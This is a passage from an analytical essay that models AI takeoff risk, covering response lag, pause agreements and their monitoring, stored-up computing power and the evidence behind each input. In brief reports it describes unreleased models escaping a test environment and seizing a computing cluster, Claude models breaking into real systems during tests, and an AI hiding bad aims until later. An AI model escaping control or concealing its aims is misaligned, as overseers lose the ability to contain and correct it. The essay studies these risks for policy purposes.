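Economists similarly divide the delay in a government's response to a recession into two parts. The inside lag is the time before the government acts, and the outside lag is the time between its action and the effect on the economy. Central banks tend to have shorter inside lags than legislatures because watching the economy is a larger part of their job.

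An AI company can withdraw a model within hours once it decides to, so most of the delay probably comes from noticing a problem and agreeing to act. AI Futures Project suggests that companies choose in advance who will respond to signs of misalignment, and give that person the authority to withdraw a model.

Governments are usually slower. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) notes that GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 in less than 100 days. A law can also be out of date by the time it takes effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions.

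Simple measures could be much quicker. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a slowdown today with little setup time. A group of governments would need longer, because they would also have to agree on who inspects whom. If they had made no preparations, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

A response can still succeed if it takes longer than the interval between new models. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new system, and a developer can postpone its release until better safeguards are ready. The delay does the most harm when dangerous systems keep running and improving in the meantime.

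### The formula with a delay

Let L be the number of months after takeoff begins before safety knowledge starts to lower the hazard. Until then, the hazard rate stays at its original level, h + k/T. Afterwards it falls at the rate s, as before. For a takeoff longer than L, the cumulative hazard is

H = (h + k/T) × [L + (1 − e^(−s(T − L))) / s]

If the takeoff ends before the response begins, H is hT + k, as if nobody had done any research. The table uses the earlier values of 0.03 for h, 1 for k and 0.086 for s.

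| Response lag | 6-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 5-year takeoff | 10-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 42% | 36% |
| 6 months | 69% | 68% | 56% | 49% |
| 12 months | 69% | 76% | 67% | 60% |
| 24 months | 69% | 79% | 81% | 74% |

In this example, a slower takeoff is always safer if the response has no lag. With a lag of 12 months, an 18-month takeoff is more dangerous than a six-month or five-year one. It has a year more exposure than the six-month takeoff, but the response has only six months to reduce the risk. Eighteen months is almost exactly the most dangerous length, and a takeoff has to last about four years to be as safe as the six-month one. With a lag of 24 months, even a ten-year takeoff is more dangerous than a six-month one.

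Shortening the lag can help as much as making safety research more productive. In the five-year takeoff with a 12-month lag, halving the lag lowers the risk from 67 to 56 percent, and so does doubling safety productivity. In the 18-month takeoff, halving the lag lowers the risk from 76 to 68 percent, while doubling productivity lowers it only to 74 percent.

The formula applies if nobody starts useful research until month L, or if research starts immediately but each finding takes L months to reach the systems in use. In a third, less gloomy case, researchers learn from the first day but can't get anyone to apply their findings until month 12, when developers adopt them all at once. The risks for takeoffs of six months, 18 months and five years are then 69, 69 and 53 percent, so the 18-month takeoff is no longer the worst. Research done before anyone is ready to act on it can therefore still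 be valuable if it applies to the later systems.

### The lead as a limit

A country that slows down alone will fall behind if it delays by more than its lead. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about a year, although the gap in ability is only four to eight months.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains how the lead can be longer than the gap in ability. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. Copying is fastest when there is a lot left to copy, so it slows as the follower catches up. If u is the ratio of copying to original research when the leader stops, and both countries had been advancing at the same steady pace, then

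lead = gap in months × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

A six-month gap becomes a 12-month lead if u is about 3.9, meaning that copying accounts for 80 percent of the follower's progress. That share would have to be 94 percent with a four-month gap and 58 percent with an eight-month gap. Nobody has measured it directly.

Response lag uses up part of the lead. If the United States has a response lag of 12 months and adds a year to an 18-month takeoff, the risk in the one-developer formula falls only from 76 to 74 percent. Halving the lag without slowing takeoff would lower the risk to 68 percent, and doing both would lower it to 64 percent. A government that can slow takeoff by a year should therefore also work on responding faster.

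The formula leaves out the danger from the rival's AI, which can reverse the ranking of policies. In Gan's model with one lab, the limit on monthly risk and the rule requiring older models for research both make catastrophe less likely. When Gan adds a foreign follower that keeps racing, the risk at full speed is 80 percent. The risk limit raises this to 97 percent and the older-models rule to 87 percent. Both slow the leader late in the takeoff, so the follower has time to build very dangerous systems. A rule that fixes the shares of computing power spreads the delay out and lowers the risk to 41 percent.

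These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the follower's takeoff continues, the risk is 99 percent at full speed and 86 percent with fixed shares.

A country could also lengthen its lead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends tighter controls on chips and better protection against copying, partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12. Using the longer pause for safety research leaves an 18 percent risk, compared with 29 percent for the 12-month pause.

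### Agreements that weaken with age

If both countries pause, neither has to worry about falling behind an open competitor. Gan estimates that a two-year pause by both would lower the risk from 80 to 7 percent, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. But each country has to worry that the other is secretly continuing.

The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause, even though neither country's AI is improving. Computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later can work faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's level if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year later, and 5.7 months if it started two years later. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating is fast enough in the first month but too slow a year later.

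Gan uses a simple game to work out when the agreement stops being worthwhile. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32 percent, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

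The less time inspectors have, the more each country has to spend on monitoring to maintain that 32 percent chance. Neither will spend more than 1.5, which is what it gains from a pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
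| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up and the cost reaches 1.5. If the leader needs a month to restart development after discovering the cheating, the agreement lasts 14.8 months instead of 18.9. If it needs two months, the agreement lasts 10.9. Each month of delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months.

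Halving the price of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the price would prevent the agreement from starting. The countries could also agree to do equal amounts of safety research and check that both do it. This would make the pause safer, and therefore more valuable to both, and extend the agreement to 25.5 months.

More evenly matched countries have less time to react. If the follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. This matters for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040 and would bring China's computing power much closer to America's.

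The dates depend heavily on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. They also depend on counting any overtaking as a serious loss, although the follower in the model would lose its lead again. Once ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and the leader still finishes the takeoff first after restarting. A temporary lead would matter only if the follower could use it immediately, for example in a cyberattack. Even under conditions that deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

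The threat to restart also has to be believable. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but that chance is 80 percent in the takeoff model. At that level of risk, a country that caught its rival cheating would be better off staying paused than joining the race. The rival would know this and ignore the threat. After about six months of safety research, racing becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

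### Computing power stored up during a pause

The growth in computing power that weakens an agreement also makes its collapse more dangerous. Plan A would restrict new algorithms from about 2030 but let countries keep building data centres. According to Forethought's Tom Davidson, total computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, takeoff would be 25 times faster than without the deal, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year might be over in two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, takeoff would be about 600 times faster and might be over in less than a day.

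Davidson calls this stored-up capacity "dry tinder". It also includes published algorithms that the agreement bans, since a cheater could adopt them almost at once. More companies and countries would also have enough computing power to start their own takeoff.

The size of the speedup is uncertain. Gan assumes that a hundredfold increase in computing power makes research ten times as fast, which would turn a one-year takeoff into one of about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. A reader of Forethought's post objected that more computing power can't speed up every step. If an experiment takes a week to produce results, it still takes a week with more chips. If such waiting made up a tenth of a one-year takeoff and everything else became 600 times faster, the takeoff would last about 37 days instead of less than a day. Even 37 days is too short for most governments to respond.

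A pause also gives people time to learn, so a faster takeoff afterwards isn't necessarily worse. Suppose a three-year pause ends in an almost instant takeoff, with the same values as before and a response lag of 12 months. The pause adds about 0.66 of state hazard, but research cuts the step hazard from 1 to 0.13. The total is 0.79, compared with 1.00 for an instant takeoff without a pause. The pause would increase the total hazard if the computing power accumulated during it made each step more than about 2.6 times as dangerous. The total could be somewhat lower if the paused systems were weak, because they would add less state hazard than the formula assumes.

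### Removing the tinder

Plan A's remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*, under which each country can destroy the data centres its rival has built since the agreement. The United States would put almost all of its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would stop working without regular coded messages from China. China would put its new data centres in Canada on the same terms.

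The scheme works only if the response is extremely fast. Davidson fears that a delay of a few days in detecting the cheating or destroying the data centres could be too long, because a very fast takeoff might be over by then. A cheater might also copy its new models elsewhere before losing the data centres.

Davidson worries most about the decision to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China followed through, both countries would lose most of their computing power. They would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could quickly replace it, which would wreck much of the economy. China might hurt its own chances in the race, because its computing power would fall from half of America's to a tenth. Leaders who hesitated for a few days might be too late, and new leaders might not think AI dangerous enough to justify the damage.

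Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could eventually carry out the threat without waiting for human approval. That would remove the delay while people reach agreement, but a false alarm could then lead the systems to destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked whether the alarm was real.

The main alternative is to stop building data centres and advance slowly through better algorithms, so that less computing power accumulates. Davidson leans towards starting this way, partly because countries could build more data centres later if the approach went badly, but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already built.

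One danger of this approach is that it would leave developers less computing power to spend on models that reason in readable text. Another is that new algorithms can leak to secret projects, while large numbers of chips are harder to hide. A discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence. That small share would be more dangerous if the project could steal better algorithms.

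### Speed limits that change with the evidence

A rule that adjusts as evidence comes in could remove the need to negotiate a new response to every danger. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator and a company that learn about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting, because some harms take time to appear. Expanding is risky because the company can't undo it, and waiting delays the benefits.

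The company may know more than the regulator. It may also care less about harm to others, or gain more than society does if things go well. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned or what it wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best result in the worst case.

The answer is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets the maximum at the level it would choose if it were expanding the technology itself, given what it knows. The company can go more slowly without penalty. A company that is more willing to take risks than society probably has a good reason when it holds back, so the regulator doesn't need to push it up to the limit.

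If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among policies with that guarantee, this is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace. This is an advantage over threats such as destroying data centres, which leaders may later abandon.

The same approach works if waiting also gives people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. But the regulator in the model can change the limit as soon as it learns something, and the company always obeys. If the regulator responded slowly, the limit would reflect old evidence, and a company could pass a dangerous level before the regulator lowered the limit. The model also has no foreign rival that could take advantage of the limit.

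Learning by doing is an argument against slowing down too early. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them.

### Could responses get faster?

Responses may become faster during a takeoff. *Additional research for Plan A* expects political will to grow as AI has larger effects on the world, but warns that this could happen too late. The Institute for Progress also expects people to demand action if serious harms appear, but fears that governments would then rush into poor measures, such as a ban on data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research, but also prevent people from using new computing power to solve other problems.

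The Institute for Progress therefore recommends deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous and where companies should redirect their resources if they reach that point. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) makes a similar proposal for robots and other machines controlled by AI. It recommends agreeing on triggers for changing the rules, and tracking how long reports take to arrive and institutions take to respond. Such preparations would make L smaller, because part of the lag would already be over when takeoff began.

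AI Futures Project also expects more capable AI systems to be useful for governance, and suggests they could inspect companies without leaking secrets, because inspectors can erase an AI's memory afterwards. But people may still take just as long to agree. Suppose a 12-month lag consists of three months to notice a problem, five to agree on a response, two to act and two for the action to take effect. If AI halves every part except agreeing, the lag falls to 8.5 months, and the risk in an 18-month takeoff falls from 76 to 72 percent.

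Waiting for visible danger has a further drawback if the warning depends on AI's capabilities rather than on elapsed time. Suppose people start responding only when AI is halfway through the takeoff. The risk is then 67 percent for a six-month takeoff, 73 percent for an 18-month one and 85 percent for a five-year one, because a slower takeoff also delays the warning. Researchers could bring the warning forward by looking for dangerous behaviour in weaker systems. If they found convincing evidence a tenth of the way through, the risks would be 62, 59 and 56 percent, and the slowest takeoff would be the safest.

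## Finding evidence for the inputs

By late 2026 there were good measurements of how fast AI is improving and how far ahead some developers are of others, but hardly any of how dangerous AI systems are or how quickly research makes them safer.

### Takeoff length

A model needs an estimate of how many months would pass between Automated Coder and TED-AI if nobody slowed down. Nobody can measure that yet, so every figure is a forecast. The AI Futures Model's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, with long upper tails. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that developers go as fast as technically feasible, which is the right assumption for a full-speed baseline.

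The estimated chance of a slow takeoff depends heavily on judgment. In December 2025 the model gave a 43 percent chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised that to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. For a similar reason, in August another forecaster, Brendan Halstead, capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case some steps in AI research can't be sped up. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates.

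Even arrival dates are uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one input of the AI Futures Model can move the predicted arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, prefers a model with fewer parts, but it built that model to predict arrival dates, not takeoff length.

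A forecast of when takeoff arrives can also shift a lot without changing the forecast of how long it lasts. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier in three months. The medians for TED-AI moved by about the same amount, so the gap between the two milestones hardly changed.

The most direct measurement of pace comes from the period just before takeoff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR compared recent progress on well-specified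 tasks with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the rate has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its estimate from benchmarks is 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times with other developers' models included. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup.

To estimate how long takeoff will last from the current pace of progress, an analyst also has to know how far away TED-AI is and how the pace will change on the way there. Suppose getting from Automated Coder to TED-AI would take four years at the historical rate. At a steady 1.3 times that rate, takeoff lasts 37 months, and at a steady 3 times it lasts 16. If the pace starts at twice the historical rate and doubles every six months, takeoff lasts a little under a year. Whether the speedup compounds therefore matters as much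 as its present size. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) finds that a naive extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

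METR's estimate surprised the forecasters whose takeoff lengths other modellers borrow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert it into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They now put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent if nobody deliberately slows down. If Automated Coder had not yet arrived when they wrote on November 10, this implies at least a 35 to 65 percent chance that takeoff takes less than 14 months. But the same model produces both the arrival dates and the takeoff lengths, so a miss that large is a reason to be less confident in the lengths too. Sarma and colleagues complain more generally that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against and independent checks on its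 influential models.

AI companies have begun to publish their own figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the tasks they were given, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. This unevenness matters because the slowest steps can limit the speed of the whole process. If AI did 46 percent of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.85 times as fast.

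In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their assumptions about long timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, which might not be far off if this trend continues. But the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure speed, because a company can give a task to an AI because it is cheaper and finish no sooner.

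The most dramatic figure is for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR (November 2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that loss on the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Nobody knows what level of loss corresponds to TED-AI, so this figure can't be converted into months of takeoff. By contrast, the Institute for Progress notes that the research group Epoch AI saw no speedup in its independent benchmarks as of August 2026. The size of the acceleration evidently depends heavily on the metric.

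The AI Futures Project has also estimated takeoff length more crudely, by comparing actual progress with AI 2027, its 2025 scenario in which takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which would stretch takeoff to about 18 months. By August the project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, which gives 13 to 17 months. These lengths fit the model's medians, but the same small group wrote the scenario and built the model, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

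In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that capability is the right thing to time. They expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If so, some dangers will build up over a much longer period than the capability milestones suggest. For example, an economy can't become dependent on AI before companies adopt it. Capability is still the right thing to time for the danger of an AI escaping human control. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right about this, most of the measurements above overstate progress towards TED-AI.

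### Safety productivity

As Gan says, nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard. The fitted value of 0.086 depends on the AI Futures Project's judgment that enforced limits would leave a risk of about 40 percent.

A modest change in that judgment changes the result substantially. If the project had said 50 percent, Gan's method would give a productivity of about 0.06, and research would take twelve months to halve the danger instead of eight. At 30 percent, productivity would be about 0.12 and halving would take six months. The project offered 40 percent as an example and stressed its uncertainty, so none of these values is much better supported than the others.

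Researchers have measured progress in alignment, but not in the right units. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evidence that AI can speed up some safety work. The Institute for Progress also reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 percent in about the same time.

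Measuring how much a method reduces the failure rate doesn't establish how much it reduces the hazard rate. Suppose a method removes 90 percent of the failures that researchers know how to measure. If those failures account for 80 percent of the danger, the hazard falls by 72 percent. If they account for only 20 percent, because most of the danger comes from problems nobody has characterised, the hazard falls by 18 percent. The experiment would look the same in both cases, but in the units of Gan's model, the 72 percent fall adds more than six times as much safety knowledge as the 18 percent fall. A method that works on a small model also may not work on an AI that understands the test.

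AI could produce a great deal of safety research without making the field much more productive if nobody can pick out the good ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

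TASTE doesn't provide a value for s either. It measures agreement with experts about which proposals look promising, and the experts could be wrong about which ones would reduce the danger. It is still a reason not to assume that safety research will speed up as much as capability research, where researchers can quickly tell from a benchmark score or a falling loss whether an idea worked.

Testing the same model repeatedly might give a closer approximation. Suppose a red team, a group paid to attack a system, gets past a model's safeguards in 20 percent of attempts in January and 10 percent in September. The failure rate has halved in eight months, which matches a productivity of about 0.087 per month. This would cover only the attacks the red team thought of, but it would at least give a monthly rate for a fixed model. A developer could run these tests on models it already has.

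### Developers and leads

Models of racing need estimates of how many developers have systems that could cause a catastrophe, how that number changes with takeoff length, and how far ahead the front-runner is.

It is hard to count the developers. The AI Futures Project's example has three frontier companies, while Gan lists five, besides the chipmaker Nvidia, that signed the September accord with the White House. Neither count includes any Chinese developer. If each company adds an equal hazard of its own, counting five instead of three raises the cumulative hazard by two thirds.

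Models with downloadable weights complicate the count further, because anyone with enough computing power can run one. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, and that the best American one was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking ability, so an analyst worried about cyberattacks should probably use the longer figure. People who run such a model add to the state hazard because the system is dangerous, but most can't train a better one, so they add little to the race.

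These gaps are useful, and fairly well measured, but they differ from the lead in several ways:

- **Unreleased models.** The comparisons use public models, and leading companies have stronger ones in-house. A company that finished its best model four months before releasing it is seven months ahead of an open model that trails the released version by three.
- **Copying.** Suppose copying accounts for 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment the leader stops, and then slows gradually as the gap closes. Gan's formula turns a three-month gap into a six-month lead and a seven-month gap into a 14-month one.
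- **Theft.** Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher built in the near future, and maybe the model itself. A successful theft would erase most of a lead at once, and no benchmark would give advance notice of it.

Evidence is most lacking on how many developers could enter the field during a slower takeoff. All these figures come from a period when the industry was moving at close to full speed. Data on how the gaps between developers changed while the leading companies slowed down would be much more informative, but none exists because those companies have not yet slowed down for long enough.

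### Response lag

Evidence on response lag is easiest to find for the part that laws specify. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to do so within 72 hours.

A reporting deadline covers only the time between a company noticing an incident and telling the government. It doesn't cover the time needed to notice the incident, agree on a response or carry it out. If the whole process takes twelve months in an 18-month takeoff, replacing California's deadline with New York's would save twelve days and, in the one-developer formula, lower the risk by about 0.3 percentage points, from 76.0 to 75.7 percent. Early reports may lower the risk far more if they also prompt people to decide faster, but no one has shown that they do.

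METR's work at Anthropic provides rare evidence of how long it can take to notice that AI progress has sped up. The faster trend in Anthropic's models seems to have begun around October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026, after an eleven-week investigation. Outsiders therefore waited about 13 months for a careful public estimate of the change, and a delay that long would take up most of an 18-month takeoff. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since it takes months of data to tell a new trend from noise, and Anthropic had the data earlier.

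Recent rule-making gives a sense of the later parts of the lag:

| Measure | Time taken |
|---|---|
| White House accord | About four months from signature (September 2026) to the deadline for minimum standards for internal controls |
| Illinois law on frontier AI | About a year and a half from signature (July 2026) to the start of required audits |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years of talks before governments agreed to start developing rules, and two more years to draft them |

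The dates come from Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026); Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026); and The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The accord is quick partly because it is voluntary. If an 18-month takeoff started the day the Illinois law was signed, it would be ending just as the law's audits began. Scholars of regulation call this difficulty the "pacing problem", which Winter and Bullock describe in *Radical Optionality* as technology advancing too fast for law to keep up.

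None of these cases gives a value that an analyst can use directly for L. The rules were made at an ordinary pace, and governments can move much faster in an emergency. L should also measure the time until a response works, but the table shows only when one is due to start. The most useful new data would be a timeline of every serious incident, showing when the behaviour began, when somebody noticed it, when the company acted and when the behaviour stopped.

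### State and step hazard

Gan assumes, without data, that the total hazard at full speed is split evenly between state and step hazard. The racing version of the model can't reproduce its assumed 18-month race if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the total. This limits which assumptions can be combined in the model, but it isn't evidence about real AI systems.

Past incidents are an obvious source of evidence, but a single incident can't show how much of the risk came from step hazard and how much from state hazard. The Institute for Progress recounts that before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models had worked together to break out of a restricted test environment and take over one of the company's computing clusters. Training had given the models new abilities and a willingness to misuse them, which suggests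 step hazard. But the models also had to be running for the attack to happen, and every further month of running them would have been another opportunity for an attack, which suggests state hazard.

Analysts might be able to separate state hazard from step hazard if they had many incidents with known dates. State hazard should produce incidents for as long as a model is in use, whereas step hazard should produce a burst after each new model. Suppose a company introduces a new model every three months and records twelve serious incidents in a year, nine of them within a month of a new model's introduction. The other three fall in the remaining eight months, a rate that would produce 4.5 incidents over the whole year. Step hazard would then account for the other 7.5, or a little over 60 percent of the total.

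Real incident records are harder to interpret. Companies test new models most intensively when they first have them, so they may find more problems then even if the danger is constant. An AI that hides bad aims creates the opposite problem. Training might give it those aims in a day, but if it waits a year before acting, the records will make a step hazard look like a state hazard. The number of incidents also depends on how many tests people run and how carefully they set them up, not only on how much time passes or how many new models appear. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

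Incidents show that some dangerous behaviour occurs and roughly how often people catch it, but estimating what share could become irreversible catastrophes still takes judgment, as experts' estimates of total risk do. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Surviving two years at a constant hazard rate would rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only rates above about 12 percent a month. That limit applies to past systems, which were less capable than those a takeoff would produce.

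A pause in training would be the best test of how risk splits between step hazard and state hazard, because only state hazard would continue. Any remaining incidents would mostly reflect the danger of running existing models. This is another reason to try a moderate slowdown early, while incidents are still survivable.

### Inputs and evidence

| Input | Best evidence by late 2026 | Remaining gap |
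|---|---|---|
| Takeoff length | AI Futures Model medians of 9 to 18 months; METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed | The distance to TED-AI, and whether the speedup compounds |
| Safety productivity | Gan's 0.086, worked back from a judgment; AI agents' success against ten alignment failures | Any link between test scores and the chance of catastrophe |
| Number of developers | Three to five leading American companies, plus Chinese ones | How many more a slower takeoff would let in |
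| Lead | Best open model about three months behind overall; open models six to seven months behind in hacking | Unreleased models, theft, and how much followers rely on copying |
| Response lag | Reporting deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days; about four months to a year and a half for recent rules | Time to notice a danger, and time until a response works |
| State and step hazard | Incidents disclosed in 2026 | Incident rates per month and per new model, and the share that could become catastrophes |

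## Testing which inputs decide the verdict

Few inputs to models of takeoff risk are based on measurements, so an analyst needs to know how wrong each one could be before the verdict changed. An input's *break-even value* is the value at which a slow takeoff and a fast one carry the same risk. To find it, the analyst calculates the cumulative hazard H of both takeoffs and changes that input until they match. The analyst can compare H directly, without converting it to a probability, because the takeoff with the higher H always has the higher probability of catastrophe.

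A full test has four steps:

1. Find each input's break-even value while the others stay at their starting values.
2. Move each input across a plausible range, and record how far the risk moves as well as whether the verdict changes.
3. Move several inputs at once.
4. Change the structure of the model, for example by letting danger continue after takeoff.

### Six months against five years

With extra developers and slow responses included, the formula for one developer becomes

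H = N × (h + k/T) × [L + (1 − e^(−s(T − L))) / s]

Here N is the number of developers, T the length of takeoff in months, h the monthly state hazard, k the total step hazard, s safety productivity and L the response lag. If takeoff ends before the response begins, H is N × (hT + k).

At the starting values in the table, the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent for a six-month takeoff and 42 percent for a five-year one. Each row changes one input and holds the others fixed.

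| Input | Starting value | Break-even value | Range tried | Six-month risk | Five-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety productivity, s | 0.086 | 0.041, between h/k (0.03) and 2h/k (0.06) | 0.06 to 0.12 | 63% to 57% | 53% to 32% |
| State hazard, h | 0.03 | 0.086 | 0.015 to 0.06 | 57% to 65% | 31% to 59% |
| Total step hazard, k | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 to 2 | 41% to 82% | 36% to 52% |
| Developers in the slow takeoff, with one in the fast | 1 | 1.7 | 1 to 3 | 60% | 42% to 80% |
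| Response lag, L | 0 | 14 months | 0 to 24 months | 60% to 69% | 42% to 81% |

Step hazard strongly affects the risk but doesn't change the verdict within its range. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 doubles the risk of the six-month takeoff, but the five-year takeoff is safer throughout. The number of developers and the response lag both reverse the verdict within their own ranges.

The break-even value for safety productivity, 0.041, lies between the formula's two general thresholds, h/k and 2h/k. In that range, the verdict depends on which takeoff lengths an analyst compares. At the break-even value, research takes 17 months to halve the danger.

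If the AI Futures Project had judged that enforced limits would leave a 58 percent risk instead of 40 percent, the method that gave 0.086 would have given about 0.041. Under this formula, someone who expects the limits to leave that much risk has no reason to prefer the five-year takeoff.

An 18-month takeoff, a more modest slowdown, has a 54 percent risk at the starting values, which is also lower than the six-month takeoff's. This advantage is less robust, though, and disappears with 1.2 times as many developers or a response lag of six and a half months.

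The overall level of danger has no break-even value, because multiplying h and k by the same number multiplies the cumulative hazard of both takeoffs by that number, and the safer one stays safer. If AI were a tenth as dangerous, the risk would be 9 percent for the six-month takeoff and 5 percent for the five-year takeoff. An optimist and a pessimist about AI should therefore rank the two takeoffs the same way if they agree on the other inputs.

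That changes if the comparison includes dangers that safety research doesn't reduce, such as a steady risk of war. At the original level of AI danger, such a risk would have to reach 0.7 percent a month to cancel the advantage of the five-year takeoff. If AI were a tenth as dangerous, 0.07 percent a month would be enough. Someone who thinks AI is less dangerous therefore has more reason to worry about other risks during a long takeoff.

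### Two harmless changes that reverse the verdict

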